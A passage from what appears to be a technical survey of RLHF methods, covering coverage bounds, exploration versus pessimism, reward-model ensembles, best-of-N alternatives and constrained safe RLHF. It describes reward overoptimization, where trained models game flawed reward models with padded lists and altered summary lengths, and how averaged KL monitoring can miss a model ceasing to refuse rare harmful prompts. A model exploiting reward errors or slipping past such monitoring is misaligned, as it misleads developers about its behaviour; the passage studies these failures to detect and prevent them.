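Under Cho and colleagues' second bound, safety on a prompt can change by at most √(C(π) − 1), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient for that prompt. In the example, this limit is 60 points, ten times the actual change. With two responses, multiplying the bound by √(0.99 × 0.01), the standard deviation of s under the reference model, makes it exact. Refusals that were nearly certain at the start are therefore harder to remove than the original bound suggests, but they can still disappear if the coverage coefficient is high enough.

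### What an average KL figure hides

Developers usually monitor the KL divergence averaged over prompts, which may barely change even if the model stops refusing rare harmful prompts entirely. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and the reference model refuses such prompts 99% of the time. A policy that always complies has a KL divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.6 on those prompts. If the KL divergence on every other prompt is 10, the harmful prompts contribute only about 0.005 to an average of about 10.

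| Behavior on harmful prompts | KL on harmful prompts | Average KL over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference model | 0 | 9.990 |
| Always complies | 4.6 | 9.995 |

Random variation between training runs would easily hide a difference of 0.005. Even a very small average divergence doesn't guarantee safe behavior. If the average is 0.01 but all of the change occurs on the one prompt in a thousand that is harmful, the divergence on those prompts is 10, more than twice the amount required for a policy to always comply. A random sample of a thousand prompts would also have a 37% chance of including no harmful prompts.

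Averaging the divergence over tokens makes the change even harder to see. In a 300-token response, a divergence of 4.6 averages only 0.015 per token, even if nearly all of it comes from the opening words that determine whether the model refuses.

The KL penalty doesn't average in this way, because the exact solution balances reward against divergence separately for each prompt. But in practice all prompts share the same model parameters, and harmful prompts contribute only one thousandth of the training signal. Developers who add a bonus can detect the problem by using a fixed set of harmful prompts to measure both refusals and the KL divergence of the first few tokens. They also need a matching set of harmless prompts, since a model that refuses everything would pass the test on harmful ones.

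## Can a learner explore boldly and deploy cautiously?

A learner can explore boldly and deploy cautiously, because the policy that gathers data doesn't have to be the policy that developers release. Researchers have methods for each, but few language-model methods combine the two. With most methods that explore deliberately, developers then release the policy that scores highest under the fitted reward. Exploration and cautious deployment also tend to rely on the same uncertainty estimate and the same labeler, so one error can undermine both.

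### A main policy and an exploring policy

In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) divide the work between two policies. In each round, the main policy is the best KL-regularized policy for the current maximum-likelihood reward. It generates one response in each pair, and a second policy, the enhancer, generates the other. Labelers compare the two, and the learner refits the reward.

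The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Let ψ be the difference between the average features of a policy π′ and those of the main policy π₁. The uncertainty of π′ relative to π₁ is then

Γ(π′) = c √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ),

where V summarizes past comparisons, as in DEPO, and c sets the confidence level. The enhancer is the policy with the largest Γ(π′) among those that satisfy

β KL(π′ ‖ π₁) ≤ Γ(π′).

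The enhancer may move away from the main policy only as far as the expected information justifies. In the student example, suppose c = β = 1 and the reward gap is the only unknown. Before any labels, the main policy gives the polite reply 10% of the time and the enhancer gives it 38% of the time. After 99 comparisons of a polite reply with a blunt one, and with a fitted gap of 1, the main policy gives the polite reply 23% of the time and the enhancer gives it 27% of the time.

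The constraint also drives the guarantee. Let π* be the best policy. If the confidence level holds, the main policy's shortfall satisfies

J(π*) − J(π₁) ≤ Γ(π*) − β KL(π* ‖ π₁).

The left side can't be negative, so π* meets the enhancer's constraint. The enhancer has the largest Γ of any policy that meets it, so the main policy's shortfall is at most the enhancer's Γ. Labels then reduce the uncertainty in the direction the enhancer explored. Since there are only d features, Γ soon becomes small everywhere that matters.

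To get within ε of the optimum, the method needs on the order of d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, where γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) and B is the maximum length of the weight vector. With d = 10 features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, it needs about 36 rounds of 26,000 comparisons, leaving out constants. The Bradley-Terry model again introduces an exponential dependence on B, and the factor 1/γ² rises from 26 at B = 1 to about 22,600 at B = 5. The theorem guarantees a good main policy only in some round, so developers still need validation data to find it. The enhancer's quality doesn't matter because developers don't release it.

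However, the main policy is trained on the best-fitting reward, without statistical pessimism. Xiong and colleagues analyze pessimism separately, for fixed datasets, by subtracting an uncertainty term from the reward. If its confidence bounds hold, one version does at least as well as the reference model on the regularized objective, however poor the data's coverage. The most literal way to explore boldly and deploy cautiously would be to run that version on the data the two policies had collected.

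They also show how to build the subtraction into DPO. If Γ(y) is the uncertainty of a response, the loss becomes

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + Γ(y_w) − Γ(y_l) ).

When the winner is more uncertain than the loser, the extra term already reduces the loss, so training moves the policy less toward the winner.

For a neural network, Γ has no simple formula, so developers use substitutes for the enhancer. They can use a different checkpoint of the main policy, change the main policy's sampling temperature, or use best-of-n sampling. With n = 8, best-of-n sampling stays within a KL divergence of 1.2 from the main policy, but it selects responses for high estimated reward, not for uncertainty.

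The experiments provide little evidence about the enhancer itself. In the main test, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the second response came from the starting model. The trained policy reached a gold reward of 2.67, against 2.15 for offline DPO. An offline method that labeled extra responses with a learned reward model reached 2.59, so most of the gain didn't require new labels from the gold model. In a larger test, three rounds of training with the best-of-8 enhancer beat offline DPO by a wide margin on AlpacaEval 2, but there was no online run without the enhancer for comparison.

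*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses pessimism inside the online loop. Each round trains the policy to beat the previous round's policy under the least favorable reward in a confidence set. This makes each step a fairly safe improvement, but the policy may never try a good option that looks uncertain, like the online pessimist in the bandit example.

### Several reward models instead of one

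A practical way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and see where they disagree. A cautious learner subtracts the disagreement from the average score, and an exploring learner adds it. The invented scores below illustrate both, using the standard deviation to measure disagreement.

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Mean minus spread | Mean plus spread |
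|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Unusual answer | −0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.13 |
| Padded list | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

Of the first two answers, the pessimistic rule releases the ordinary one, and the exploratory rule sends the unusual one to a labeler. Suppose the padded list is a poor answer that all five models overrate. The pessimistic rule releases it, and the exploratory rule gives it little priority for labeling. During exploration, the policy may generate the list anyway, and a reliable labeler's judgments would then lower all five scores, but this correction isn't possible with fixed data.

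In early experiments, cautious scoring reduced overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five small reward models, differing only in their random seeds, on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model with a quarter of the labels flipped. It scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a multiple of their variance. When choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses, both rules avoided overoptimization and improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Using the plain average still led to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

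Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a more guarded conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

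Ensembles with different pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. In choosing the best of several summaries, the largest models had these win rates against the supervised fine-tuned model:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may make some of the same errors. The plain average usually did about as well as any cautious rule, which suggests that more of the benefit came from averaging out independent errors than from pessimism.

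Ensembles did not remove the errors that their members shared. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chat model's answers were in list format, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was summary quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) confirms this in theory, showing that as an ensemble grows, its policy converges to the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

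Pretraining several models takes much more compute than fine-tuning several copies of one model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces compute further by putting three output layers on a single network. In its test, this design matched the gold reward of a full three-model ensemble after one training epoch instead of three. These savings reduce diversity, though, and the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues worked because their members were diverse.

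### Asking where the models disagree

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used an ensemble to choose which responses to label. For each prompt, a small Gemini model wrote 100 candidates, and the learner picked two for comparison. Ten small networks on top of the language model's internal representation supplied ten versions of the reward. They tested two ways of using them:

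- **Infomax** picks the pair for which the ten predicted win probabilities vary most.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws one of the ten rewards at random and takes its favorite response, then draws again until it gets a different favorite.

Thompson sampling is a randomized alternative to optimism that chooses each response about as often as it looks best under some plausible reward. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, probably because it kept selecting responses that were uncertain but had no chance of being the best. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000.

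The ten networks approximate the true distribution over plausible rewards. According to *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), computing that distribution exactly is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that such networks may underestimate uncertainty far from the data, as ordinary ensembles do.

The 2024 study trained only the reward model. The system explored during training but used no caution in deployment, where it answered with whichever of 100 candidates had the highest estimated reward.

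In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also trained the language model. Their 9-billion-parameter Gemma model generated 16 responses per prompt, and they used 100 small networks, which added less than 5% to the parameter count, to select the pair whose predicted outcome varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

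With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched an offline method trained on 200,000. Some of this tenfold reduction in labels comes from updating the models online and from adding a small constant to the training signal, which prevented a late collapse. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they extrapolated that figure from fitted curves. They returned to the infomax rule, which had performed worse than Thompson sampling two years earlier. One possible reason is that their candidates came from an improving policy, so fewer of them were very poor.

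This design uses its uncertainty estimates to explore, but not to make the policy cautious. The 100 networks only select questions for the labeler, and the policy learns from a single reward estimate. The KL penalty ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent parameters, so nothing in the loss keeps it near the original model over a long run. Subtracting the existing uncertainty estimates from the training signal would take little extra computation. Both studies used a larger reward model as the labeler and as the final judge, so neither could detect labeler error.

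### Caution when choosing a response

A developer can also wait to apply caution until the model answers a user. But best-of-N sampling becomes less cautious as N grows, because it always returns the response with the highest estimated reward. Suppose 99% of the reference model's responses are ordinary, with an estimated reward of 0.5, and 1% are strange, with an estimated reward of 1. Best-of-100 returns a strange response 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 nearly always does.

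Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead sample from

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β},

where r̂ is the estimated reward and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the exact solution for a chi-squared penalty without the KL term that χPO adds. In the example with β = 0.1, λ is 0.405 and the strange reply has a probability of 0.01 × 5.95, or 6%, however many responses the model generates.

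The method first generates N responses and finds the λ for which the factor max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β} averages 1 over them. It then goes through sampled responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its factor, and returns the first one it accepts. In the example, it accepts about one response in six.

With ε for the reward model's root-mean-square error and C for the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, as before, the shortfall is at most, up to constants,

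√C ε + βC + ε²/β,

as long as N is at least of order R/β, up to a logarithm, where R is the range of the rewards. These are the same three terms as in χPO's guarantee. With the best β, the bound is of order √C ε, and no method can do better in the worst case. Best-of-N can't match this for any N, because N sets both how widely it searches and how much it trusts the reward. Its error shrinks only like ε^(2/3), which is 0.046 for ε = 0.01, leaving out constants and C.

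In the main experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, answered school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 responses per question. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the model's ordinary answers:

| Reward model | Pessimistic rule | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.1 ± 1.0 |
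| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |

Caution clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made no clear difference with the two strongest. On two other benchmarks, most differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also gave the pessimistic rule an advantage, since Huang and colleagues chose its best β but didn't tune N for best-of-N. They suspect that right-or-wrong answers are an easy case for best-of-N, and that graded tasks such as judging proofs would show a larger difference between the methods.

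The rule doesn't change the model's weights, so it could be used after any kind of exploratory training. However, it requires generating and scoring many candidate responses for each answer. It also judges a response's uncertainty only by how rarely the base model gives it, so it doesn't protect against common responses that the reward model overrates.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about harm

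A learner can also be optimistic about one quantity and pessimistic about another. In constrained bandits, each option has an unknown reward and an unknown level of harm. A cautious learner considers only options whose upper bound on harm is within a limit, and picks the one with the highest upper bound on reward. Uncertainty about an option's reward therefore encourages the learner to try it, while uncertainty about its harm can rule it out.

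*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies this idea to general reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a policy known to be safe. While acting, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost the safe policy would still incur, and switches to the safe policy before the total can exceed a budget. It explores optimistically only in a learned simulation. As data accumulate, the cost estimate becomes less pessimistic and the agent can explore further. A theorem guarantees that the agent stays within the budget in every episode.

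The drawback is that the learner is slow to find out about options that might be harmful. The earlier model refused a harmful prompt 99% of the time, and optimism at β = 1 raised its compliance to 7%. Suppose refusing has a harm score of 0, complying has a score between 0 and 1, and the average score must not exceed 0.02. The pessimistic bound assumes complying scores 1, so it allows at most 2% compliance, and a labeler sees only one compliant answer in 50. If enough labels eventually show that complying scores at most 0.1, the limit rises to 20%, well above the 7% that optimism would choose.

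*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this delay with a separate exploration policy that is optimistic about cost as well. That makes sense where a violation during training does no real damage. A language model's text usually harms nobody before a user reads it, so a developer could apply the pessimistic cost bound only to the released policy. An agent that runs commands or sends messages during training needs that bound while it explores.

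Language-model training has the cost constraint but seems not to have combined it with optimism about reward. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model of helpfulness and another of harm. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the harm model learns both from comparisons and from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, training maximizes

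E[r − λ(c − τ)],

where c is the estimated cost and τ the limit, and λ adjusts during training to balance reward against the constraint. The cost here is a single best estimate, with no allowance for uncertainty. HC-RLHF comes closer to the bandit rule. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), it replaces the constraint on the estimated average with a high-confidence guarantee. (The "optimistic" steps in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) are a way to stabilize the optimization and have nothing to do with uncertain rewards.)

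Even when a reliable bound keeps the average cost within its limit, some answers can be harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem safety compensation. If the cost is −1 on 90% of prompts and 5 on the other 10%, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero even though a tenth of the answers are clearly harmful. A separate limit for each kind of prompt would prevent this, but it would require enough labels for each kind.

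### When the labeler is wrong

None of these uncertainty estimates measures labeler error, and collecting more labels only reinforces that error. If the enhancer finds a response that the labeler overrates, the main policy will learn to give that response.

Caution at release can still help, but only if the candidate responses come from the right model. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand response fooled the labeler. At β = 0.1, the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues selects that response 0.6% of the time if the candidates come from the original reference model. If they come from a policy trained on the flawed labels at the same β, the response starts at 13% and the rule raises it to 69%, because it no longer counts as rare.

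Separate labels for harm offer a different kind of protection, since a response wrongly rated as helpful may still be correctly rated as harmful. Separate validation data for choosing which policy to release can help for the same reason. If one language model supplies the helpfulness labels, the harm labels and the validation data, a single flaw in that model can affect all three.
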